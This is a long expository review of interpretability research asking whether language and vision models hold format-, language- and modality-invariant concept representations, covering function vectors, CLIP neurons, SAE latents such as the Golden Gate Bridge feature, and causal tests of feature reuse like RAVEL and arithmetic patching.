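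Another experiment shows that the concept vector does not simply mean "English antonym". Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, and added a concept vector extracted from English prompts. The model became more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* for *vivo*, although the effects were smaller than in the original experiment. The vector apparently strengthens the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language of the answer. An invariant representation must work this way because, by definition, it contains nothing about the language.

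Function vectors from French prompts carry a signal about language, and Opiełka and colleagues describe them as equivariant. Strict equivariance would require a change of language to alter the vector in the same way for every relation, and one of their results counts against it. In the mixed English and French prompts, vectors from Spanish examples increased the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French examples did. An equivariant vector from Spanish prompts should have favoured Spanish words. Opiełka and colleagues interpret the effect as a general signal for a foreign language or for translation.

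Concept vectors hardly work without examples in the prompt. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 experiments, function vectors made Llama-3.1-70B perform the task 58 per cent of the time when the prompt was a single word, compared with 2 per cent for concept vectors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50 and 14 per cent. It seems that a function vector can start a task, whereas a concept vector mainly strengthens one that the prompt already suggests.

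### Why the most invariant heads have little effect

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the concept-vector heads detect which relation the prompt is about, and the function-vector heads carry it out. This fits an observation from 2025 that concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. It also fits the steering results, since strengthening a detector's output would matter most when two relations compete. The second explanation is that the concept-vector heads are a backup circuit, which operates independently and has little effect on the answer as long as the main circuit works. The two sets of heads are at similar depths in the model, which is some evidence for this explanation, because one would expect detectors to come earlier.

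Removing both sets of heads, separately and together, would help to decide between two explanations. If the concept-vector heads are a backup, removing them alone should do little harm, but removing them once the function-vector heads are gone should do much more. If the function-vector heads depend on the concept-vector heads for information, removing the concept-vector heads should change the function-vector heads' outputs.

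*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) has since used a different task, in which models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The concept score covered eight patterns, written with German words, English words or symbols, in open-ended or multiple-choice form. These formats include German multiple choice, the kind of combined change that the earlier experiments lacked. In all 17 models, removing the heads with the highest concept scores reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The average extra loss was largest, at 20.7 percentage points, when 19.5 per cent of heads were removed. For function-vector heads, the largest average extra loss was 42.6 points, with only 12.5 per cent removed.

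The concept heads clearly contributed to that task, which counts against the idea that they are only a backup. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment removed a fifth of Llama-3.1-70B's heads, or about a thousand. If the two rankings overlap more than chance, as they did in the earlier study, those thousand concept heads would include more function-vector heads than a random thousand would. Pinier and colleagues also note that random controls from the same layers would help separate the effect of which heads are removed from the effect of where they are.

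Other researchers selected heads differently and found invariance and causal effect in the same ones. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give examples with prompts that state an instruction, such as "The antonym of push is". They looked for heads whose output, when converted directly into vocabulary tokens, contains a word for the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On average, the two styles of prompt shared 73 per cent of these heads. Activations from either style had similar effects when inserted into a prompt without instructions or examples, the kind of prompt on which concept vectors were weakest. Activations from a related task did not have these effects.

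The criterion for selecting these heads was lenient, requiring only one suitable word among the top ten tokens in at least a tenth of the prompts of a given style. The insertion results matter more than the 73 per cent. They contrast with *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which reports that function vectors from instructions and from examples rely on different, partly overlapping components. How much two formats appear to share therefore depends on the method for selecting heads. Neither comparison included multiple choice.

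Whole attention heads may be the wrong unit. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. They took activations from 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, and kept the directions that varied most closely with the correct answers, about 70 of 4,096 dimensions. They wrote the same examples as symbols, as questions and answers, and as ordinary sentences. The average cosine similarity between formats was 0.98 within the subspace, compared with 0.89 for the full activations and 0.79 for the remaining dimensions. Copying only the subspace from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy.

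A nearly invariant component can therefore exist inside activations that are less invariant as a whole. But Tang and colleagues took their measurements at layer 30 of 32, where the model's next word is almost determined, and the correct next word is the same in all three formats. A subspace fitted to the correct answers could be stable because it represents "Paris", or capital cities in general, rather than the relation between a country and its capital. Multiple-choice prompts would be a good test, since the answer would be "(b)" in one prompt and "(d)" in the next. If the subspace still grouped those prompts by relation, it would be a better candidate for a concept than the concept vectors, because the model also relies on it.

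### A failure to find "previous" and "next"

The 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues reports a negative result from a search for invariant representations of "previous" and "next" in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. In one format, the models continued familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday or seven → eight. In two others, the prompt contained a row of letters or words mixed with dots and an asterisk, and the model had to name the nearest letter or word before or after the asterisk.

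No head scored above 0.16 for grouping these prompts by relation, whereas the best head scored 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. If the scores include every prompt the paper describes, the maximum possible values for the two sets would be about 0.87 and 0.82, so the measure would not explain the gap. The larger model still did well on the tasks, with 98 per cent accuracy on the familiar lists and 62 per cent on the rows with an asterisk. It must have had some way to find the next item, apparently a different one for each kind of prompt.

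Opiełka and colleagues connect this to a weakness in how models solve letter-string puzzles, such as "If 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'ghi' become?" Llama-3.1-70B solved 35 per cent with the normal alphabet, between 5 and 10 per cent when the prompt stated a new alphabet with a few letters out of order, and none when the alphabet was shuffled more thoroughly. A model with a general concept of "next" should be able to apply it to any order it is given. The activations for these puzzles also grouped by kind of task, with no common representation of "next".

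The comparison with antonyms is not quite fair. Asking for an antonym in French changes how a task is presented, but finding the day after Monday and finding the word to the right of an asterisk are arguably two different tasks, since the first depends on a memorised sequence and the second on positions in the prompt. English uses "next" for both, but a network that handled them separately might not be missing anything. The shuffled alphabets avoid this objection because every puzzle involves finding the next letter in a given order, but accuracy on them was near zero, so there may have been no correct representation to find. RSA on cosines would also miss a relation that the model encodes as movement around a circle, which is how it might encode the order of weekdays. The result is good evidence that these two models had no single dominant direction for "next" across the tasks, but weaker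 evidence that they lacked the concept, because that depends on whether all the tasks share one.

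## Invariance across languages, images and code

The experiments on antonyms changed the form of a text but used only text, and all their languages use the Latin alphabet. A concept in the strong sense should survive larger changes, such as from a word to a photograph, from English to Japanese, or from a sentence to a drawing written as code. Large changes make surface explanations less likely, because a photograph of a bridge shares no letters with its name. Two other explanations, association and translation, then matter more. With association, a unit may respond to different inputs because they tend to occur together rather than because they stand for the same thing. With translation, the model may convert every input into one favoured form, such as English words, and the unit may respond only to that form.

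### Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists found this kind of invariance in people before anyone looked for it in language models. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. While the patients looked at pictures, the researchers recorded single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The review *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their later report of a neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her name spoken by a computer. Another neuron did the same for Saddam Hussein.

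Because a photograph, a printed name and a synthetic voice have no shape or sound in common, the researchers concluded that these neurons represent the meaning of a stimulus rather than its appearance, and called them concept cells. In the 1960s, Jerome Lettvin had already imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski had proposed something similar.

The results show that the neurons are selective, but not that each represents only one person, because each patient saw very few things. Suppose the 80 other pictures were a random sample of everything the patient could recognise. A neuron that responded to 3.7 per cent of those things would still have a one in 20 chance of staying silent on all 80. For someone who can recognise 10,000 people, places and objects, 3.7 per cent is 370 of them. Using a small set of pictures can also cause researchers to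 miss concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name. It adds that any of the silent neurons might have proved to be a concept cell if the patient had seen the right picture.

The other objection is that such a neuron may respond to a set of associated people rather than to one person. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired at a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not fire when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. Both results are errors if the neuron represents Aniston, but perhaps not if it represents *Friends*. The Winfrey neuron also fired, though more weakly, at the actress Whoopi Goldberg. More photographs of Aniston would not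 settle what such a neuron represents, since both readings predict a response to most of them.

A later experiment is harder to explain by association. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three responded to a picture of something else when the task required comparing it with the neuron's preferred concept, but not otherwise. A fixed link between the two should have produced a response either way. Unlike an ideal detector's, the neurons' activity apparently depended on what the patient was attending to as well as on what was on the screen.

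### CLIP's multimodal neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar neurons in an artificial network, CLIP. CLIP combines an image network with a text network and was trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. The researchers studied the image network, which received text only as part of a picture. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron they showed from the older image classifier InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not to drawings or text.

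The content varied somewhat in these observations along with the medium, since a spider and a superhero are different things. Association clearly affects the neuron's responses. It also affects those of a Donald Trump neuron, which Goh and colleagues examined with about 650 hand-labelled images. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him. It fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues thought the term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into such units, and instead compared them to topic features in word embeddings.

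CLIP's training can explain this behaviour without a concept of spiders. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" both fit captions that mention spiders, so a neuron that tracked only which captions are likely would respond to both, as well as to Spider-Man.

Because these neurons respond to text, words written on an image can make CLIP misclassify it. When Goh and colleagues put the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. They then tested several target classes, adding text to 1,000 images for each. They considered an attack successful if the target became the most likely class, and did not count images that CLIP had already assigned to the target.

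| Text added | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. "Shark" is part of its target's name, but "meow" and "$$$" are only associated with their targets. OpenAI traced the "$$$" attack to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. This neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI also found that a handwritten label in an ordinary photograph was often enough to fool the model.

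People also respond to written words, so these errors do not show that the neurons should ignore them. Someone who reads "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua thinks of pizza, and in the Stroop test people name the colour of ink more slowly when the letters spell a different colour. But people can represent both that the label says "pizza" and that the animal is a dog. In CLIP, the word and the object contributed to the same classification score, and the classifier did not keep them separate. A response to both word and picture therefore shows that two very different inputs activate the same unit, but not that the unit represents the object itself rather than a topic, or that the model can combine the unit's response with other information to identify the object in the image.

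The invariance also did not extend to every script. A neuron for positive messages responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected words in a non-Latin script with their meanings.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example from a language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and about 12 million of them were active at least once in a large sample of text. One latent was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

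"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested the specificity of a Golden Gate Bridge latent by sampling about 1,000 of its activations from the SAE's training data. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored each text from 0, if it was unrelated to the bridge, to 3, if the latent cleanly identified the bridge. Strong activations all scored high. Weaker ones scored lower, and many occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or other monuments.

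*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the median text on which the latent is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure. The critic compares the latent's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", since it describes only the extreme case. This weakens the claim that any activity signals the bridge more than the claim that strong activity does. Few texts mention the bridge, so even rare stray activations can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose one token in a million refers to the bridge and the latent always responds to it, but the latent also responds faintly to one unrelated token in every 100,000 tokens. Then ten of every eleven activations are irrelevant.

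Whether the weak activations matter depends on what later layers do with them. Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations affect the model most. They also observe that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. If the model's answers also stayed the same, that would be more direct evidence that the weak activations are noise.

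The test of invariance to language used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. This latent had the highest average activation of all latents in every example. Some of the sentences, such as the Greek one, transcribe the sound of the English name, while the Russian one translates its meaning, so no single string of characters could explain the result.

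The language and script varied while the subject stayed the same, but much else stayed the same too. The sentences also mention San Francisco or the strait and describe a suspension bridge, so a latent for the whole topic might also activate on them. There are separate latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, which is evidence against the broadest version of this explanation. The opening sentence about the nearby Bay Bridge in each language would have been a better control. All the sentences name the bridge, so they don't show whether the latent responds to a description without the name. Templeton and colleagues call this only a basic check, and say they found it hard to measure how reliably a latent responds to everything that fits its label.

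The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, which is more surprising because its SAE was trained only on text. An SAE trained on both text and images might have combined two separate patterns into one latent, but this one could not have, so the overlap between words and pictures must already have existed in the model's activations. Translating names into English could not directly explain the response to a photograph, although the model might have recognised the bridge and internally produced something like its English name. Association could still explain the response, since the model was trained on many pictures of the bridge alongside text about it.

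In the final test, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing the latent at ten times its maximum activation, and Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then released a public version of the model with the latent turned up, and its replies kept returning to the bridge. In the announcement, the company called features "concepts" without distinguishing the two. The latent does more than detect the bridge, because it also influences the output, but a latent that encoded a strong association with the bridge rather than the concept of it would have the same effect.

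### Eyes in prose, ASCII art and drawing code

The Wikipedia sentences all contained some name for the bridge. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar used drawings that contain no names in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results that Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They had Claude make simple faces in ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and in SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions and colours. They removed every description, including comments in the code, and recorded latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

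One latent responded to the eyes in both faces and to prose about eyes in several languages. An @ sign activated it only after enough of the face had appeared. In the SVG file, a circle for the outline of the face had to come before the circles for the eyes. The two drawings showed the same part of the face in different media, and neither contained a word for "eye".

In code for a drawing of a dog, latents from the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4.5 were robust to changes in a shape's colour and size but not to changes in the order of the code. When Tarng and colleagues moved one eye to the start of the file, the eye latent responded to it much less. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code, and no nose latent activated until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Someone looking at the finished picture would hardly notice either change. This failure of invariance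 is partly unavoidable, because a language model reads from left to right and a circle at the start of a file could be anything. A fairer test would measure the model's activations at the end of the file, while it answers a question about that first circle.

The mistakes are more informative. The eye latent also activated to some extent on the dog's ears and nose. When the shapes that formed the mouth were far from the eyes in the code, the strongest "mouth" response was to the dog's red collar. The latents may represent something like "probably an eye, given what has come so far", which would allow for errors on ambiguous shapes. Or they may track positions where the word "eye" is likely to appear, because people often label the parts of a drawing in their code. Comparing drawings that have ordinary labels with drawings that have misleading ones would help distinguish these explanations.

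Tarng and colleagues also tried steering Sonnet 4.5 while it wrote SVG code to draw a new face in the style of an example. Turning down a latent for producing the word "smile" changed the smile into a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Turning up a "cat" latent added ears and whiskers. They had found these latents using plain sentences, so the effect on drawings is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for words and drawings. But latents that promote a particular output word steered the drawings better than latents that respond to a thing in the input, so the best evidence for invariant recognition and for invariant control comes partly from different latents.

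### Errors, functions and types in program code

Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to mistakes in program code. It was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, three languages with very different grammar. The latent might have been responding only to the string "rihgt", so they also put the misspelling into directions in English prose ("turn rihgt"), and the latent did not respond. It did respond to division by zero and to function calls with invalid inputs. The code that activated it varied in language and kind of error, but always contained a mistake.

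Another plausible explanation is that the latent predicts the error message that usually follows such mistakes. The steering results fit both explanations. With the latent set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. With the latent set to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault. In a variant with one extra symbol in the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly. The rewriting is harder to explain if the latent only predicts error messages, but Templeton and colleagues warn that it depended on details of the prompt. They also say this was the only clear case they had found of a latent that spans many programming languages. Latents for Python syntax carried over partly to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell.

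Another latent is harder to explain by word associations in the training data, because the prompt alone defined what its trigger meant. It was active on the name of a function called "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, and inactive when the code defined it as multiplying them. It also handled indirect definitions. In one example, "foo" added, "goo" multiplied, and "bar" called one of the two. The latent was active on "bar" when it called "foo" but not when it called "goo", although both programs contained an addition.

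North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Beyond Syntax*, studied variable types in code, such as whole number or text. In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found attention heads that moved information from the type to the variable's name in Python, Java and Go alike. A probe trained on one language could usually identify the type in another. When tested across languages, probes on the residual stream were 95 to 100 per cent accurate in the largest model and 72 to 99 per cent accurate in the smallest.

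The evidence for a shared representation of types is weaker than these figures suggest. All three languages use the word "int" for whole numbers, so a probe that only recognised a copy of that word would transfer too. North and colleagues also kept only heads that behaved this way in all three languages. This guarantees that the selected heads are shared, but it doesn't show how much of the processing other heads do separately for each language.

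North and colleagues raise the possibility, as a question for further research, that the models convert other languages into something like Python in their early layers, so that the "general" heads are really Python heads. Removing the shared heads lowered the Python probe's accuracy on Python to between 30 and 55 per cent, whereas the Java probe still reached at least 85 per cent on Java. The Go results fit this idea less well, because the Go probe's accuracy on Go also fell to 40 per cent in the largest model.

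### One computation in several human languages

The same suspicion arises about English, which dominates the training data of most language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French or Chinese. They approximated the model's internal computations with sparse latents, estimated how strongly each latent influenced later ones, and manually grouped latents with similar roles.

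Much of the computation was the same in all three languages. Latents for smallness and for antonyms together activated latents for largeness. Other latents represented the language of the question and helped determine the language of the answer. The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the antonym latents with synonym latents taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold", again in the right language. If the model had only associated "small" with "large", we would not expect the researchers to be able to change the relation and the adjective independently.

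The result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that function vectors for antonyms carry information about the language of the examples. A function vector sums the whole outputs of several attention heads, so it can contain both a shared latent for antonyms and separate latents for French. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and their methods would not necessarily pick out the same units.

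Translation into English remains a partial explanation, because Haiku's shared latents connect more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depend more on latents specific to a word and language. If the middle layers contain a representation of largeness that happens to lie closest to the English word, that representation can still be invariant. If they contain the English word itself, they should also contain its ambiguities. For example, French has separate words for the animal and the cricket bat. A French sentence about the animal should therefore activate latents for cricket if the model has replaced the French word with "bat", but not if it represents the animal.

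In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to separate a word's meaning from its language. They copied activations from one translation prompt into another with a different word and different languages, then examined which word and language the models produced. The output language became fixed at an earlier layer than the meaning, so by choosing the layer, they could change either one while keeping the other.

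They then averaged the activations for one meaning over several languages and inserted the average into a new translation prompt. The models translated it at least as well as before, and usually better. To see why this is informative, write the activations for a meaning in language i as c + lᵢ, where c is common to all languages and lᵢ is specific to one. The average over n languages is

c + (l₁ + … + lₙ)/n

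If the language-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and equally long, averaging over four languages halves the length of the language-specific component and leaves c unchanged. A model that relies on c should therefore translate well with the average. If c were zero, the average would be a mixture of four unrelated representations, each at a quarter of its strength, and translation should get worse.

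Here the language varied while the meaning of a single word stayed fixed. The average worked, so the model is unlikely to use entirely separate representations for each language. It could still be translating into English internally, because c could be its representation of the English word. The task was also always translation, which obviously favors shared representations across languages.

### Class words and descriptions

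A more demanding change replaces a word with a description that doesn't contain it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers must represent many properties in the same way under both. Their theorem concerns any property f that a linear part of the model can read out in every context c, so that

w · h(c) = g(f(c))

for a fixed vector w and some function g. It follows that contexts with the same value of f have the same projection on w, however much they differ otherwise. But the assumption that one w works in every context already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem cannot show which properties a given model reads out like this, and that question needs experiments.

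In one experiment, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention head of Llama-3-8B, using only descriptions that never named the class, like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They then gave the model the class word itself. For four animal classes, they compared the 32 latents most active on the class word with the 32 that most often appeared among the top latents for the descriptions. The two lists shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

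The class words were not in the SAEs' training data, so the overlap does not come from how the latents were fitted. But its size is hard to judge, because some latents may respond to any mention of an animal, or to almost any text. If 15 of the top 32 latents did so, an overlap of 15 for mammals would be no evidence of a shared representation of mammals. The overlap between the word "mammal" and descriptions of birds would be a natural baseline, but the paper's main text gives no overlaps between different classes.

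In another comparison of classes, Saurez and colleagues found that in 97.6 per cent of heads, the activations for an animal class word were closer in angle to the average description from its own class than to those from other classes. They also classified the descriptions, without any training, by projecting them onto the directions of the class words. The best head assigned 84 per cent of the animal descriptions correctly. Picking the best of 1,024 heads on the same 300 descriptions inflates this figure, but not by much, since the best head would reach only about 24 per cent if every head were guessing among the six classes.

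This model therefore has some connection between class words and descriptions. Their content is not quite the same, since a description of a dolphin gives much more information than "mammal" does, and only class membership stays fixed. The comparison used only English, so translation between languages cannot explain the result, but association could. "Eiffel Tower" and "France" occur together so often that the words in the description might activate the latents for France without the model determining which country the description refers to. "The country just south of the one with the Eiffel Tower" would separate the two explanations, because its words are associated with France but it refers to Spain.

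## Causal use and reuse across tasks

A latent could respond to France under every name and description and still have no effect on anything the model writes. Invariance describes only how the latent responds to inputs. Its effect on the output depends on how later layers use it, which researchers can find out only by changing the latent.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give an example of why this matters. Suppose a model refuses a request. It may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have reacted to the mention of a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but the first mechanism is much more likely to work on new requests. To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers measure an item's indirect effect,

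IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, and z₁ is the value of the item z on that input when no one intervenes. The second term is m after a researcher sets z to another value, z₂.

### Invariant but idle

Training can easily leave a model with features it doesn't use. If later weights W read from the residual stream, adding εv to the activations changes what they receive by εWv. This change is zero when v is perpendicular to every direction they read, and training creates no pressure to remove such a v unless it does harm. The residual stream also keeps information the model no longer uses, because each layer adds to the running sum and need not subtract anything.

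A model can represent weekdays in a circle without using that circle for weekday arithmetic. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations, and on similar prompts for months. In Mistral and Llama models, the activations for the days and months lay in circles. GPT-2 has such circles too, but its accuracy on both tasks is trivial. Its circles may still help with something else, such as predicting the next day in a timetable.

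A component with an indirect effect near zero may still contribute to the model's answers, because another mechanism may take over when researchers disable it. This was one explanation for why the attention heads with the most format-invariant antonym representations had little measured effect on the model's answers.

### Effective but unused

Successful steering with a vector does not show that the model normally uses that vector. For example, adding the output vector for the word "French" late in the network makes the model more likely to output "French", whatever the text is about. This shows that the last layer works as designed, but it does not show how the model recognises French.

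In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, predicts singular or plural verbs. After "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb should be plural because the subject is "dogs", although "woman" is closer. They trained SAEs on the model's components and measured how strongly it favored singular verbs with ln(P(singular)/P(plural)), combined over 367 verb pairs so that no single pair, such as "is" and "are", would dominate.

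Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in the fifth layer that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set its value on the last token of prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Without intervention, however, the latent's value followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause ("woman"), not that of the subject. They concluded that the model does not use this latent for the long-distance agreement they were studying. It probably helps with the verb inside the clause. After this, they also checked whether a candidate latent's natural values fell into separate ranges for appropriate and inappropriate contexts.

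That check would improve most steering studies, including the one that amplified the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A latent that varies naturally with a property and affects the output within its normal range meets the condition of causal use, but its content may still be narrow. For example, a latent that means only "the next verb is plural" would pass, but a representation of plurality should also affect the choice of "they" over "it" or "these" over "this".

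### A definition of reuse that can fail

A claim that a latent is reused across two tasks should satisfy three requirements. The latent must be the same in both tasks. The tasks should share little vocabulary, especially in their answers. And the content assigned to the latent in the first task must predict the effect of changing the latent in the second. Researchers sometimes call a latent reused because it is active in both tasks, but that standard is too weak, since a latent for full stops is active in nearly every task.

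Suppose researchers find a candidate for "the language of this text" while a model names the language of passages. They might use the following test:

1. Find the item on task A, and write down its content and the effect that this content predicts on task B.
2. Freeze the item. Nobody may refit the direction, pick different latents or rename the content after seeing results from task B.
3. On task B, replace the item's value with one that it takes on a different input.
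4. Repeat the intervention with random directions and with other real latents, matched for the size of the change.
5. Measure properties that the change of content should leave alone.

Here task B could be to continue new passages, and the intervention could give the item its German value while the model reads French. The model should then continue in German. A vector that only promotes the word "German" would pass on task A, but on task B it would insert "German" into French sentences. Its effect there would be large, and still the wrong one. The amount of reuse can be expressed as

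R = P(predicted answer | item changed) − P(predicted answer | control changed)

with both probabilities measured on task B. Random directions alone are a weak control because a model may be insensitive to most of them. Other latents that are active on the same inputs make a harder comparison.

A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because the model may use the item at a different layer or token position in task B. Researchers can search for the right place if they search on one set of prompts and report results on another. The test resembles Evans's Generality Constraint, but it can cover only a finite sample of the combinations that the constraint requires.

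### Checking that other properties stay put

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known measure of side effects. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and continent. As the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace one part of its activations with that part's value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the part encodes continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If it encodes only continent, the same replacement should leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak".

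The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model's answer changes to the other entity's value. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

Several of the methods they compared look for a subspace of the residual stream. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, while the model itself stays frozen. The intervention is

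h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ comes from the original prompt and h₂ from the other one. Training adjusts R until the replacement produces the intended answers. A multi-task version also trains R to leave answers about other attributes unchanged.

The table gives scores for Llama2-7B in per cent. Huang and colleagues held out either entities or prompt templates. The first row follows from the definition of the scores, not from their experiment. An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 100 on prompts that the model answers correctly.

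| Intervention | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents, chosen by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE latents did slightly worse than no intervention at all, and even the best method gained only 10 to 16 points. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues chose latents that helped a classifier predict the attribute, not those that changed the answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of SAE tests, instead trains a mask to select which latent values to move from Tokyo to Paris. On a test of this kind, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit therefore shows that the activations can be changed selectively, but not that the latents are the model's own units.

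All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they did separate language from continent. In one case, replacing the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues reasonably treat such failures as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

A perfect Iso score is not always desirable for a concept, though. If a model came to represent Paris as a Japanese city, it should also place Paris in Asia, because Japan is in Asia. RAVEL would count that inference as interference. Before testing for reuse, researchers should decide which other answers should change with the new content and which, such as the first letter of "Paris", should stay the same. They could then count the expected changes in favour of the item and only unexpected ones as side effects.

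### Sums, months and weekdays

Arithmetic offers unusually clear predictions because a wrong number is easy to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues found that latents involved in explicit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the text contains no sum, for instance when the model predicts a date. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) went further and moved the result of one task into another within Llama-3.1-8B.

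They compared ordinary additions, such as "6+8=", with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?" The model might answer the August question by rotating around a circle of months, computing 8 + 6 modulo 12 to get 2, or February, directly. Alternatively, it could compute 14 and then convert this to February.

Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to each task separately and found that the model combines the inputs at about layer 18 in every task. Just before that layer's MLP, they could change either the starting month or the number of months alone and get the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, replacing the starting month worked far less well, and replacing the result began to work. They could not reliably detect a circle for the result at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

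They then patched activations from sums into questions about the calendar. Activations from "6+8=" should make any month question produce "February". The model gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as it answers correctly without intervention. Random guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time for weekdays and less often for months and hours.

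The reverse experiment distinguishes the two hypotheses better. Activations from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14, not 2. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching from month questions with these sums made the model produce different numbers. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, patching produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

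This meets the definition of reuse well, because the answers to the two tasks have no words in common and the content "14" predicts a different answer in each. However, Feucht and colleagues patched within the combined subspaces of both tasks, so they had fitted part of the item on the second task. But they trained each subspace only on its own task, so neither subspace was trained to turn sums into months.

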